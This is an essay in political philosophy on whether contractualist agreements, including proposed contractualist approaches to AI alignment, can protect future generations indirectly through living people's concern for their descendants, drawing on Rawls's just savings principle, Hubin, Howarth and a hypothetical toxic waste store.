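# Including future people indirectly through living people's concern for descendants

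## Agreements, parties and people not yet born

In contractualist theories, a principle of justice is justified if people would agree to it under fair conditions. Some researchers now apply this idea to artificial intelligence, proposing that an AI system should act on principles that the people it affects would agree to. Any such theory has to specify whose agreement counts. Many versions include only living people, although the principles they choose may affect people born long after they die. A common reply to this worry is that living people care about their children and grandchildren, so people not yet born do not need to be represented separately in the agreement.

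In *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, Arrhenius and Andersson describe constructivist contractualism as a method in which "we all" sit down, metaphorically, and discuss the principles. It appeals because it does not require belief in a moral order that exists independently of people. But "we all" could mean the present citizens of a liberal state, everyone on Earth, or every human being who will ever exist, and the choice may change the result. The best-known example of the method is John Rawls's original position, an imagined meeting at which the parties choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, their talents or their idea of a good life. Someone who does not know whether she will be rich or poor has no reason to choose rules that favour the rich.

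AI researchers face a similar problem, since people disagree about what is good and somebody has to decide which values a system will act on. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, held that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true ones. According to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, one of his suggestions was to have people choose principles for AI from behind Rawls's veil.

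In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling go further and treat alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They think two familiar proposals, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance once a system works in many domains and among many parties. They also think both proposals have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people it affects. They argue that AI should instead be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process. A system that schedules operations for a hospital, for example, would be aligned if its rules for ranking patients came out of a process that was fair to the patients as well as to the administrator who bought the system. The phrase "the people it affects" is not limited to people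 now alive.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, put the ideal into a formula. Ideally, they write, everyone whom a decision might affect would meet and negotiate. They score an arrangement x by multiplying together the gains of all N affected agents:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δu is one agent's gain from the arrangement, compared with how that agent would fare without cooperation. The best arrangement has the highest product, and one that leaves anyone with no gain scores zero, however well the others do. Multiplying gives different answers from adding. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, a related paper on moral psychology, Levine, Chater and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest sum,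 $20, but the first would never agree to that. Giving them five each produces the largest product.

A *party* is someone whose interests or wishes count directly in the hypothetical agreement, so she has her own factor in the formula. Her place in the agreement is a *seat*, which gives her interests weight whether or not anyone else cares about her. *Indirect inclusion* means that someone without a seat has weight only through a party who cares about him. For example, a mother who argues at a town meeting for a safer crossing outside the school includes her son indirectly, but his interests get no weight if she cares more about parking.

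*Future people* are people who will live but are not yet alive, such as whoever will be drinking from the town's wells in 2200. *Merely possible people*, such as a second child a couple is considering having, might or might not exist, depending on what the parties decide.

### Why seats for the unborn look awkward

Future people have nothing to bargain with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that people who never live at the same time cannot cooperate or exchange anything, and that the earlier ones have almost all the power. The living can use up resources that later people will need, while remote later people cannot affect the welfare of anyone now alive. If agreement means bargaining, this puts future people at a serious disadvantage. Levine and colleagues explain that a bargainer who would fare badly if the talks failed tends to get less,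 which is why workers who can easily find other jobs win better offers. People who have not been born cannot even leave a negotiation. Their paper concedes in a footnote that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights, and Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, lists judgments about future generations among those that the theory cannot easily explain. Rawls's version has less trouble here, because nobody behind the veil of ignorance knows of any advantage they could use.

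Future people's wishes are also unknown. Arrhenius and Andersson raise this worry about the "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, that Rawls's parties use to measure people's shares. Rawls draws his list of these goods from ideas in present political culture. A list drawn from the culture of two hundred years ago would have looked rather different, so the parties may be giving later generations a measure of welfare that those generations would reject. This is a problem for fine-grained questions, but a smaller one for basic needs. We can know that people in 2300 will want clean water without knowing their tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a right to subsistence, which someone can have without anyone knowing who that person will be.

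The problem is worst when the outcome affects who will be born. Which person comes into existence depends on which egg and sperm meet, so anything that changes when people conceive, or with whom, changes who is born. The Encyclopedia cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, most of them of people who would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part. Large policies on energy or land must have similar effects. N in the formula is then no longer fixed, and the people whose gains are multiplied differ from one arrangement to another, so the parties cannot be identified until the outcome is known. Some of them would not exist without the agreement, which leaves it unclear what baseline to measure their gains against.

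### The reply and what it depends on

A defender of agreements among only living people can include future people indirectly, through the parties' concern for others. Even Levine and colleagues, who base morality on bargaining, say that people's interests typically include concern for others, especially friends and family. If a woman wants her grandchildren to live well, their welfare is part of what she bargains for. Nobody has to guess at the preferences of strangers or reserve a place for people who may never be born. And since practically everyone who will ever live will descend from people alive now, hardly any future person would lack an ancestor among the parties to an agreement that included all living people.

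In 1971, Rawls regarded the parties to his agreement as representing family lines. For anyone in the next generation, he wrote in a passage that Arrhenius and Andersson quote, "there is someone who cares about him in the present generation". Later generations might be included through a chain of concern: a grandfather cares about his son, the son cares about his daughter, and so the grandfather has reason to protect her too. This approach also has a practical advantage. Living people may not reliably keep obligations to remote strangers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and an agreement based on what they already want demands less of them.

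So the reply is a serious one. For its conclusion to follow, though, four things have to be true.

1. Someone living cares about each future person. An ancestor at the table is not enough, because people can have descendants they never think about. Nor is it enough that most future people have someone. A person whom no party cares about has no weight in the agreement, and no seat to fall back on.

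2. The care is strong enough. Suppose a living woman and a person born after her death are to share ten units of some resource. If both have seats and value the units equally, the product is largest at five each. If only the woman has a seat, she decides alone. Let her rank the possible splits by her own share multiplied by the other's share raised to the power *a*, where *a* is 1 if she cares about that person as much as herself and 0 if she does not care at all. She then leaves 10*a*/(1 + *a*) units. With *a* at 1 that is five, exactly what a seat would have secured. With *a* at one half it is about 3.3, and at one tenth about 0.9.

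3. The care survives into the agreement. Parties trade, and someone may give up a safeguard for her great-grandchildren to win something she wants more. The rules of the meeting can also remove it. Rawls normally assumes that his parties take no interest in one another's interests, so he had to add concern for the next generation as a special assumption. Anyone who designs an agreement to screen out partiality, meaning the extra care people have for those related to them, risks screening out the very thing that was supposed to protect future people.

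4. The care covers questions about who will exist. Concern for descendants is usually concern for people one expects to have. If the parties are deciding how many people will live, or whether a further generation will live at all, it is much less clear whom their concern is for.

A failure at any of these points leaves some future people out, even if others remain well protected.

### A test and a leaking waste store

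We can test the reply by asking whether the agreement would come out about the same if future people's interests counted directly. Counting them directly means giving them some weight, and the obvious choice is the weight everyone else gets. Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights for everyone's welfare as a reasonable default for an AI system that cannot work out a full bargain. Small differences between the two agreements should not defeat the reply. If the living would set aside slightly less than equal weighting requires, their concern still achieves most of what direct representation would.

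A hypothetical town has to store toxic waste permanently. A clay pit is cheap but will one day leak into the wells, reducing the welfare of the people living there at the time by 100 units. A deep vault will not leak, but building it would reduce the present residents' total welfare by 30 units. Engineers can predict the date of the leak, and we can compare three cases, in which it happens after 20, 150 or 500 years. The same number of people fall ill in each case, and their illnesses are equally severe.

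If the victims' interests count directly and equally, it makes no difference when the harm occurs. A loss of 100 is worse than a loss of 30, so the town should build the vault. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare should count for less because it comes later, but anyone who favours such discounting has to defend it openly as a claim about what we owe later people. Uncertainty is a separate matter. If there is only an even chance that anyone will live in the town in 500 years, the expected harm falls to 50 units, whether or not the future residents have seats.

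If only living people are parties to the agreement, the date of the leak may matter a great deal. A leak in 20 years would poison many of the parties, along with children already at school. The residents would probably pay for the vault out of self-interest and ordinary parental love, and children born in the meantime would benefit too. This case poses little difficulty for the reply, partly because it requires so little concern for the unborn. In 150 years, nobody now living will be alive, and the people using the wells will be roughly the grandchildren of the grandchildren of today's small children. In 500 years, some seventeen generations will have passed, many of the town's present families will have moved away or died out, and the residents may descend mostly from people who now live elsewhere.

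The living will build the vault even if they care less about those distant residents than about themselves, as long as they count each unit of later harm as more than three tenths of a unit of their own. This supports the reply, because even weak concern gives the right answer when the harm is large and the precaution is a small burden. If the vault imposed a burden of 90 units on the living, their concern would have to be three times as strong.

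Arrhenius and Andersson make a different objection with a starker case. One person plants a bomb in a park that kills several children, and another plants a time bomb that kills several children some generations later. They argue that most people would condemn both acts for the same reasons. But if later children count only through a chain of other people's affections, the reasons differ. The first bomb is wrong because it violates the children's own standing as free and equal persons, and the second because of what the children's deaths would mean to somebody the parties care about. A defender could answer that people often care about their grandchildren for the grandchildren's own sake. That seems right for descendants one can picture, but it is harder to say of the seventeenth generation. The objection would stand even if the vault were built every time, but the test compares only results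 and so leaves it out, which is generous to the reply.

The waste store also shows where the comparison becomes unclear. Over 150 years, building the vault rather than the pit will change who works where, who meets whom, and so who is born. Residents who care about their descendants, whoever those turn out to be, can still prefer the vault, because people will be using the wells either way. But suppose the only alternative to the pit is to close the valley for good. Nobody would then be born there, so nobody would fall ill there in 500 years. Concern for descendants gives the residents little guidance on whether the people who would otherwise live there, some of them made ill by the leak, should exist at all. Counting interests directly does not settle this either without first deciding whether people who may never exist have interests that count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes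 one view on which only the interests of people who actually exist at some time count.

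## Rawls's parties as heads of families

The residents who have to store toxic waste must decide what they may do to later people, whereas Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), dealt mainly with what each generation must provide for the next. He called his answer the principle of *just savings*. The savings include machines, factories, knowledge, culture and the skills that keep fair institutions working. He thought a poor society should save little and a richer one more, and that net saving could fall to zero once just institutions were secure. He did not think anyone could specify the rate precisely.

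Rawls wanted to derive this principle from the original position, like his other principles of justice. He concluded that he could do so only by changing what the parties want.

### Why self-interested parties would save nothing

The parties do not know which generation they belong to, or whether their society is poor or rich, agricultural or industrial. We might expect this ignorance to protect later generations, just as ignorance of one's class protects the poor, since a party who votes to use everything up may belong to a generation that inherits nothing.

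But the parties do know that they are all alive at the same time. Rawls calls this the "present time of entry" interpretation of the original position. Whichever generation they are, earlier generations "have saved or they have not", and nothing the parties agree to can alter that. Suppose that saving costs a generation 10 units of welfare and gives the following generation 15. The parties' own gains and losses are then:

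| | Earlier people saved | Earlier people saved nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The parties save | 15 − 10 = 5 | −10 |
| The parties save nothing | 15 | 0 |

In both columns the parties are 10 units better off if they save nothing. Nobody at the meeting loses, because the people who would have received the savings are not there. Yet if every generation reasons this way, all of them end up with 0, when all but the first could have had 5. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, describes this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

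Some critics think Rawls went wrong at this step. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, points out that Rawls tells the parties to assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose. Those principles apply to every generation in which justice is possible, so the parties should assume that their predecessors complied too. They can then ignore the top right and bottom left of the table, which leaves a choice between 5 and 0, and they will choose to save. R. M. Hare, whom Partridge quotes at length in *Rawls and Posterity*, argued similarly that a party who chooses a principle for all generations is choosing it for her predecessors as well, and that her inability to affect the past is irrelevant.

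Rawls comes close to this view in section 44, where he asks the parties to suppose that all other generations save at the same rates. Hubin noticed the passage but doubted it was Rawls's considered opinion. If Hubin and Hare are right, most of the savings problem disappears without appeal to family feeling. The exception is the first generation, which gives up 10 and inherits nothing. Rawls thought its members would accept the principle because they cared about their immediate descendants.

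### An assembly of all generations

Rawls accepted that there was an alternative to changing the parties' motives. If the meeting included representatives of every generation that will actually exist, he wrote, the veil of ignorance would be enough. A refusal to save would then hurt some of the parties, and none of them could rule out being among the losers.

Rawls rejected this because he meant the original position as a way of reasoning that anyone can take up at any time, by arguing for principles without relying on facts about herself. In 1971 he objected that a gathering of everyone who will ever live would stretch fantasy too far and would no longer be a natural guide to intuition. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he replaced the remark about fantasy with the statement that such a conception "would lack a clear sense".

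The complaint about fantasy is not very convincing. Hubin replies that imagining a meeting of everyone now alive also takes fantasy, and he thinks a single person reasoning behind the veil would be a better guide than a meeting of any size. Brennan and Noggle (1999), in *Rawls's Neglected Childhood*, add that Rawls already asks us to imagine not knowing our own sex, and that we often imagine what later people would think of us for using up a resource. Hubin also thinks Rawls does not need to bring in anyone from another generation. The parties could be contemporaries without knowing it, so they could not be sure that refusing to save would hurt only people outside the meeting.

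The worry about whether the assembly makes sense is more serious. Rawls's principles apply only where there is moderate scarcity, meaning neither abundance nor desperate shortage. Hubin finds a paradox in an assembly of only those generations that will live in such conditions. Whether a future generation will live in moderate scarcity depends partly on how much earlier ones save, and so on the principle the assembly chooses. We would have to know what the assembly chose before we could say who should attend. Brandstedt raises a similar difficulty about an assembly that includes merely possible generations. It is hard to imagine negotiating over principles that may prevent some of the negotiators from existing.

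Partridge suggests another reason Rawls makes the parties contemporaries, although he admits that Rawls never states it directly. For Rawls, a society is an association whose members cooperate for mutual advantage, and principles of justice set the terms of that association. People who never live at the same time are not associates in this sense, so contemporaries are the natural people to choose the principles.

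### Ties of sentiment between generations

Rawls changed the parties' motives rather than stipulating that they have duties to their descendants, because he wanted to derive duties from conditions that did not already contain them. In section 22 he describes the parties as deputies for "a kind of everlasting moral agent or institution", with goodwill that stretches over at least two generations. He suggests thinking of them as heads of families. A father who wants his son to live well has a reason to save for him, even if the son can give nothing back.

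The table shows what difference this makes. If the parties count each unit that goes to the next generation as worth *a* units of their own, saving changes their position by 15*a* − 10, whatever they inherited. They will therefore save if *a* is greater than two thirds.

Rawls uses the family only as an example. He says it is essential that each party care about the well-being of some people in the next generation, and he presumes that different parties care about different people. He also stipulates that every member of the next generation has someone now living who cares about them, and concludes that everyone's interests are protected.

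The further stipulation adds more than it may seem to. Suppose a village has three parties and four children. If all three parties care about the same child, nobody cares about the other three. If each party cares about a different child, one child still has nobody. Everything Rawls said before the further stipulation is true of this village, yet the fourth child's interests have no weight of their own. Rawls gives no argument for the stipulation. He may have thought it followed from the picture of families, but a child can have parents who do not care about him. The revised edition omits the claim from the corresponding paragraph.

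The veil of ignorance still gives the fourth child some protection. The parties do not know what place in society their own children will have, and they must choose general principles. A mother who wants clean water for her child must therefore want it for children in every position her child might occupy, and the fourth child drinks from the same well. But no party's child can be one whom nobody cares about, so the parties have no reason to spend anything specifically on children whose relatives take no interest in them. Rawls therefore needs his stipulation to be true of everyone in the next generation, not just most of them.

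If everyone cares about their descendants, and each later generation cares about its successors in the same way, Rawls thinks that the veil of ignorance links the interests of all generations. The parties still have to settle the rate of saving. He asks them to imagine that they are fathers, and to compare what they would set aside for their sons with what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers. When they have found a rate for every stage of development that seems fair from both sides, they have the just savings principle.

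### The charge that Rawls fitted the motive to the result

Critics often say that Rawls gave the parties these feelings only because he wanted them to save. In the passage Partridge quotes, Hare wrote that only an "ad hoc restriction" kept Rawls's parties from agreeing to consume all the world's resources.

This would not have troubled Rawls much by itself. He says openly that he wants to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution". If a model of fair reasoning gives an answer we are confident is wrong, we have some reason to think the model left something out. Brandstedt sets a stricter standard, requiring any change to the model to fit ideas of the person and of society that people in a democracy already hold. Parental concern arguably meets that standard. Rawls could also say that he did not invent the assumption for this purpose, since he had already used it in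 his argument for equal liberty.

*Justice between generations* (English 1977) raises a harder problem. Rawls never says how strongly the parties care about their descendants, so we cannot tell which principle they would choose. English asked whether they would starve to send their children to college, or would only settle for a cheaper car. In the paper's numerical example, parties who give their children's welfare half the weight of their own satisfy everything Rawls stipulates but save nothing, while parties who give it nine tenths the weight do save. Someone who already believes that justice requires saving can pick the higher figure, but then the conclusion rests on that belief, and the parties' agreement adds no support for it.

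Rawls had used much the same objection against theories with benevolent and well-informed parties, asking "what is the relative strength of benevolent desires?" His comparison of fathers and sons does not establish how strong the parties' concern for their descendants is. It relies on what a son feels *entitled* to claim from his father, which is already a judgment about fairness, and the parties have no agreed standard of fairness until they have chosen their principles. Rawls claimed only that the parties would accept certain limits on savings principles, but they would not accept even those if their concern were weak enough.

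The criticism is also stronger because Rawls had alternatives. English wanted the parties to come from different generations, and Brandstedt lists the political philosopher Brian Barry among those who found an assembly of all generations promising. Brandstedt thinks this solution is more or less ad hoc too. Even if he is right, an assembly of all generations would at least not require anyone to guess how much parents love their children.

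### Mutual disinterest

Partridge compares remarks that Rawls makes within three consecutive paragraphs. Rawls says that it is essential for each party to care about some members of the next generation, that a conception of justice should not presuppose "extensive ties of natural sentiment", and that his account involves "no particular theory of human motivation".

Strictly speaking, the assumption about families is consistent with mutual disinterest, which means only that the parties take no interest in *one another's* interests. Rawls allows them to care about third parties, so two heads of families can compete for a piece of land while each loves his own children. In his summary of the original position, he describes the parties' motives as "mutual disinterestedness (limited altruism)".

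This answer works only while the children are third parties, but generations overlap. A sixty-year-old woman and her thirty-five-year-old daughter can both reason about justice. If both are parties, the mother's concern for her daughter is concern for another party, which Rawls rules out. If only the mother is a party, her adult daughter has to rely on her for representation.

The assumption also fits badly with Rawls's reason for making the parties disinterested. He wanted to assume as little as possible, so that his principles would not depend on people happening to be fond of one another. English thought that parties full of concern for their children were a large departure from this aim. The departure is small in that Rawls relies on only one kind of affection, but future people have no other protection. The parties protect poor contemporaries because any of them might turn out to be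 poor, but they protect a person in the next generation only because one of them is fond of him. In his own version, Hubin tries to avoid this by keeping the parties disinterested and having them allow for the children they may love in real life.

### Why the family, and why two generations

Hubin's best-known objection is that Rawls has put himself on a slippery slope. If the parties may care about members of their families, Rawls has to explain why they may not also care about members of other associations, and why their goodwill should extend to one or two generations but not to three.

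Rawls's choice to limit the parties' concern to their families matters a lot, because a theorist who can give the parties any sentiment can get almost any savings principle. Parties who cared about the future members of their church would save for the church, while parties who cared equally about every future human being would protect them all, and Rawls would not need to mention families.

Partridge worries that family feeling is too narrow. He thinks heads of families would adopt a principle that favoured their own descendants at everyone else's expense, and he imagines one family owning Yellowstone Park as a private estate for ever. This seems unfair to Rawls. Behind the veil of ignorance, a party does not know which family is hers, and she is far more likely to belong to a family excluded from the park, so she would not agree to let one family keep it. Partridge makes a stronger objection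 when he asks why a principle that rests on the concerns of family heads should bind adults who have no children.

Rawls can give Hubin a partial reply. He says that the parties need not be heads of families, and he describes two generations as a minimum. So he could say that he assumed only as much sentiment as he needed to connect one generation with the next, and that anyone who wants to assume more has to show why it is necessary. That limit is principled, but it leaves remote generations unprotected. In the case of the waste store, parties with goodwill towards their children and grandchildren would pay for the vault if the clay pit were going to leak in 20 years, but that goodwill alone would give them no reason to pay if it were going to leak in 500. Rawls would have to stipulate concern for very remote descendants, which is no longer a weak assumption, or show that concern for the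 next generation commits each generation to all the others.

### Injustice inside the family

Feminist critics objected to the phrase "heads of families." Brennan and Noggle cite the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who noted that when the parties are heads of families, questions about justice within those families go unnoticed. The veil of ignorance makes a party consider every position she might turn out to occupy, but a party who knows she is the head of a family knows she is not one of its weaker members. She has reason to want fair rules between families, but no self-interested reason to want rules that protect a wife from her husband or a child from his father.

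English had made a similar criticism, writing that Rawls "makes the family opaque to claims of justice". In a note, she compared this with economists' habit of treating a household as one individual and so not studying how its members divide housework and child-rearing. Brennan and Noggle show how much can go wrong inside a family. In Canada during the 1980s, a parent had killed more than two thirds of the child homicide victims whose killer was known.

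Rawls could meet part of this objection by dropping the word "heads", since his argument requires only that each party care about someone in the next generation. If every adult is a party in her own right and does not know her place in her family, she has reason to want protection for wives as well as husbands. Children are a harder case because they would still enter the agreement only through an adult who cares about them, and that adult may be wrong about what is good for them or may be the person they need protection from. Brennan and Noggle therefore think the two problems are in tension. Rawls made the parties heads of families to protect people not yet born, and this left him with less to say about children already alive.

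### The case for the assumption

The best defence of Rawls is that his assumption is weak and widely true. He supposed only that the parties care about some people in the next generation, as most parents and many people without children do. He did not assume that they love humanity or have strong feelings about the distant future. He called the change "natural enough", which is fair as a description of ordinary people.

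Although Partridge rejects the assumption, he agrees with Rawls that the parties need a motive. A savings principle is not much use if nobody will keep it. Each generation could enjoy what it inherited and pass on nothing, without fear of retaliation from the dead or the unborn. Parties who know this will want some assurance that real people can live up to the agreement. Hare's solution does not provide that assurance, because it shows only which choice would be consistent. Parental love is an obvious candidate for the motive, though Partridge thinks a wider human need to care about things that will outlast us would serve better.

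Brennan and Noggle reply that to the extent that people care about future generations, they do not need a requirement of justice, and to the extent that they do not care, an argument based on their concern gives them no reason to accept one. But people who care may still need one. A mother who wants her children to have clean air cannot secure it by herself, and she may not try if she expects everyone else to keep polluting. She therefore has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Rawls made a related point when he wrote that collective saving has many aspects of a public good.

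The claim about people who do not care is more damaging. If a man objects to Rawls's rules for helping the poor, Rawls can tell him that he would have agreed to them if he had not known whether he would be poor. If the man objects to saving for the next generation because he cares about nobody in it, Rawls can say only that the man would have agreed if he had cared, and the man may accept that and still ask why it should bind him.

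Pomona College's *Rawls's informal presentation* (2012), a set of lecture notes, argues that Rawls should have accepted that the parties would not require saving. The notes say that people typically care a great deal about their descendants and want to save for them, but that it would not be unjust if they did not. This is a reasonable view of a poor generation that declines to make a rich one richer. The lecturer concedes that it is much less appealing when the question is whether people may poison the air and water. If the residents choose the clay pit, they make later people ill rather than merely declining to give them something extra, and it would be strange if this were unjust only because someone now alive happened to care about them.

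Brennan and Noggle report that Rawls later replaced the assumption, in *Political Liberalism*, with a rule about what the parties would want earlier generations to have done, and that he gave English part of the credit.

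## How far concern passes from one generation to the next

Rawls stipulated that his parties care about the next generation. Hubin thought he could derive a duty to save from parties who care about nobody. His parties know which generation they belong to, how developed their society is and what resources it has left. They do not know whether they will have children or whom they will love, and Hubin adds a "veil of volition", which keeps the wants they will have in real life from influencing their deliberation. But they do know the general fact that people in their society tend to care about their offspring so much that they partly identify their children's interests with their own.

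This fact gives the parties a reason to save as insurance. A party who agrees to save for the next generation may turn out to have no children, or not to care about the ones she has. She will then have lost relatively little, unless the saving caused terrible hardship. But if she refuses to save and turns out to be a devoted parent, Hubin writes, the goods she gained by refusing will seem a "small and bitter compensation" for knowing that her children must live in a ruined environment. Suppose each party would lose 10 units by saving, and a devoted parent would lose 40 if her children's world were spoiled. A party who goes by expected losses will agree to save if she thinks her chance of being such a parent is better than one in four.

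Hubin concludes that the parties would choose a strong principle. It requires people to treat the interests of the next generation at least as if they were interests of people now alive, except where this would cause severe hardship. (If things were that bad, he thinks, people might well have a duty not to have children.)

Hubin's version avoids the slippery slope he saw in Rawls's, because psychology determines how far the parties' concern reaches. The parties save for the people whom parents in their society actually care about, which Hubin thinks means "the next generation or two". If people had the same vital concern for remote descendants, the duty to save would extend to those descendants too.

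But the duty can also shrink. Hubin accepts that if people had no concern even for the next generation, they would have no duty of justice with regard to it. A society that brought up its members to be indifferent to their children would release itself from the duty to save for them, which seems backwards. We would normally say such a society had two faults, its indifference and its failure to save.

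### Whom the polluter wrongs

Hubin thinks we have duties *regarding* future people without owing those duties *to* them. He compares these to a critic's duty to interpret a dead author in the most plausible way, a duty he doubts the critic owes to the author. He finds it hard to make sense of owing something to someone who is not yet a person. He also follows the philosopher David Hume in holding that justice applies among people of roughly equal power, where even the strongest is vulnerable to the weakest. Later generations can do nothing to earlier ones, so Hubin thinks their relationship is more like that of beneficiary to benefactor. In his view, if we spoil the earth so badly that the next generation lacks the essentials of a decent life, we act unjustly toward our contemporaries, not toward that generation.

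Hubin's account seems to identify the wrong victim. Suppose the town's clay pit leaks in forty years and poisons a girl not yet born. On this account, the town owed a safer store to the people living when it made the decision, because any of them might have been her parents. They have a complaint because she is ill, but she has none of her own, at least as a matter of justice.

Who is owed the vault matters because it can affect whether the town has to build it. People can usually give up what they are owed, as a lender can forgive a loan. If the town owes the vault only to its living residents, and they all vote for the clay pit, they have apparently given up their claim. Yet most of us would think the girl still had a complaint, which her parents could not give up for her. Hubin could answer that his principle comes from a hypothetical agreement, which an actual vote cannot cancel. He would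 then have to explain why the residents cannot waive their own claim, and the obvious explanation is that the claim exists for the girl's sake.

Hubin says we have a duty of beneficence to promote the conditions for the happiness of people in the far future, and that we usually act wrongly if we fail to do so. But he addresses readers who believe that duties of beneficence generally give way to duties of justice. On that view, a modest claim of justice by someone now alive could override a very large claim on behalf of people in 500 years. So the girl's great-great-grandchildren have weaker protection than their ancestors, and they have it only because Hubin adds a second duty that does not come from the parties' concern.

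### Hubin's replies to the chain

The obvious way to extend Hubin's duty to distant generations is through the chain of concern from parent to child, which the philosopher John Passmore called the "chain of love". If this works, the duty can cover the seventeenth generation even if nobody alive today cares about that generation.

Hubin first considers the chain as a defence of Rawls. Rawls's parties, moved by sentiment for their children and grandchildren, could agree to save just enough for those two generations and let supplies run out afterwards. A defender may reply that the children will care about their own children, so the parties cannot represent them properly without representing everyone who follows. Hubin thinks this reply has much in its favour but that Rawls cannot use it. If Rawls lets the parties act on their children's real-life interests, he has no good reason to forbid them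 to act on their own real-life interests. Those already include their children's welfare, so even disinterested parties would save, and Rawls did not need to add any sentiment.

Hubin's own parties do act on the interests they may have in real life, so he has to answer the chain argument directly, and he gives two replies.

He says first that nobody can guarantee that later parents will go on identifying with their children. This is true, but it only makes concern for distant descendants less certain and doesn't rule it out. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of being as devoted as the last, the chance that all of the next seventeen would be is about 42 per cent. A party buying insurance would not ignore a 42 per cent chance.

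Hubin puts more weight on the second reply. The parties care about the next generation only because they know that, if they become parents, they will identify with their children. People do not in fact identify in this way with remote generations. The chain may show that they *ought* to care about remote descendants, but a party looking after his own interests wants to protect, in Hubin's words, "only those he does have", not those he ought to have.

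Whether Hubin's reply works depends on what identifying with someone involves. If a mother takes on *all* her daughter's interests, and one of those is that the grandson should live well, then the mother already has an interest in the grandson, and no "ought" is required. Hubin's reply can succeed only if her identification is partial, and he does say only that parents identify with their children "to some extent". This is realistic, since a man may want his daughter to be healthy and prosperous without taking any interest in the choir she loves, although he would be sorry to see her lose it. Her children mean more to him than her choir, but it is not obvious that her descendants five centuries later do.

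### Howarth's chain of obligation

Someone who wants the chain to reach further could accept Hubin's point about what people feel and argue instead from what they owe, as Howarth (1992) does in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*. He thinks the present generation's desires may be "too capricious" to protect later generations.

His argument has two main premises. One is that justice requires an equal distribution of resources among people who are alive at the same time and would benefit from them similarly. The other is that it is wrong to put people in a position where they cannot meet their moral obligations to third parties. Children are alive at the same time as their parents, so by the first premise parents owe them opportunities as good as their own. The children will one day owe the same to their own children. By the second premise, parents therefore wrong their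 children if they leave them too little to meet that obligation.

Howarth illustrates this with a society that lives on corn. Each generation of adults inherits a stock, eats some and plants the rest, which grows for the next generation. Suppose the population is constant, the stock is 140 units, planted corn doubles, and a life is barely worth living on 10 units.

If the adults of generation 0 think only about equality with their existing children, they can eat 90. The remaining 50 grow to 100, and the children can also eat 90. The remaining 10 grow to 20, so generation 2 and everyone after it can eat 10 each and live at subsistence. Generation 0 has treated its children as equals, and it has no direct duty of equality towards generation 2, whose members do not yet exist.

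However, generation 1 will have infants by the time it decides how much to eat, and it must treat them as equals too. It has inherited 100 units, which can support only 50 for every generation from then on. Its members must either eat 90 and treat their children unfairly or live on much less than their parents did. Howarth thinks it is unjust to leave them with that choice. If generation 0 wants the first three generations to eat equally, it can eat only about 79 units. For four generations the figure is 74, and for five it is 72. The last generation included in any such plan will also have children it must treat as equals, so the same argument always adds another generation. As more generations are included, the amount generation 0 can eat falls towards 70, which leaves the stock at 140 for ever.

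The chain extends as far into the future as anyone could want, without assuming that we owe anything to people who do not yet exist. Its weak point is the second premise. In Howarth's example, Generation 1 can meet its obligations by eating 50, but it cannot then live as well as its parents did, so the complaint is about unequal shares. Someone might hold that parents owe their children an equal inheritance but are not responsible for what the children must then give away. We do not usually think that a father has to leave his son more money because the son has a large family.

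I hesitate to call this indirect inclusion, even if both premises are sound, because Howarth's infants are in effect included in their own right. Each generation's obligation to the next has full force, so it does not weaken as it passes down the chain. Concern based on affection may weaken, since a parent can love her child and still put herself first.

The argument also depends on there being children. LSE's *The Chain of Love and Duty*, an essay based on an article by the philosopher Anca Gheaus, bases a similar argument on what existing children need for a good life, including the chance to raise children of their own in adequate conditions. The essay then imagines a world in which nobody starts life as a child or brings up children. It concludes that a generation in that world could perhaps use up all the resources and end human life without violating any duty of justice. Someone who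 finds that conclusion hard to accept probably thinks later people have claims that do not depend on a chain.

### Two formulas for concern

To see how much affection is lost along the way, we have to say what a parent cares about. She may value her child's whole welfare, including whatever part of it depends on the grandchildren. Let u(t) be how well generation t's own life goes apart from any concern for others, and let *b* be the weight each generation gives to the next. The total welfare of generation t is then:

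V(t) = u(t) + b·V(t+1)

V(t+1) contains b·V(t+2), which contains b·V(t+3), and so on. Substituting each into the one before gives:

V(0) = u(0) + b·u(1) + b²·u(2) + b³·u(3) + …

Generation *n* therefore gets a weight of *b* to the power *n*. The HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, a guide to economists' work on the subject, makes the same substitution.

Alternatively, a parent may value only what her child has to live on. She wants her daughter to eat well, and corn that the daughter gives away to the grandson does not count. The formula is then V(t) = u(t) + b·u(t+1), and it ends there. The weights look like this:

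| | Children | Grandchildren | 5th generation | 10th generation | 17th generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole welfare, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000008 |
| Whole welfare, b = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Child's own consumption only | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It isn't monstrous for parents to give their children half the weight they give themselves, but if each generation does this, the parents' concern for the tenth generation is about a thousandth of their concern for themselves. With a weight of 0.9, it is about 35%. The middle row gives the strongest support for the claim that concern is passed on, and that support is quite good for the first century or two.

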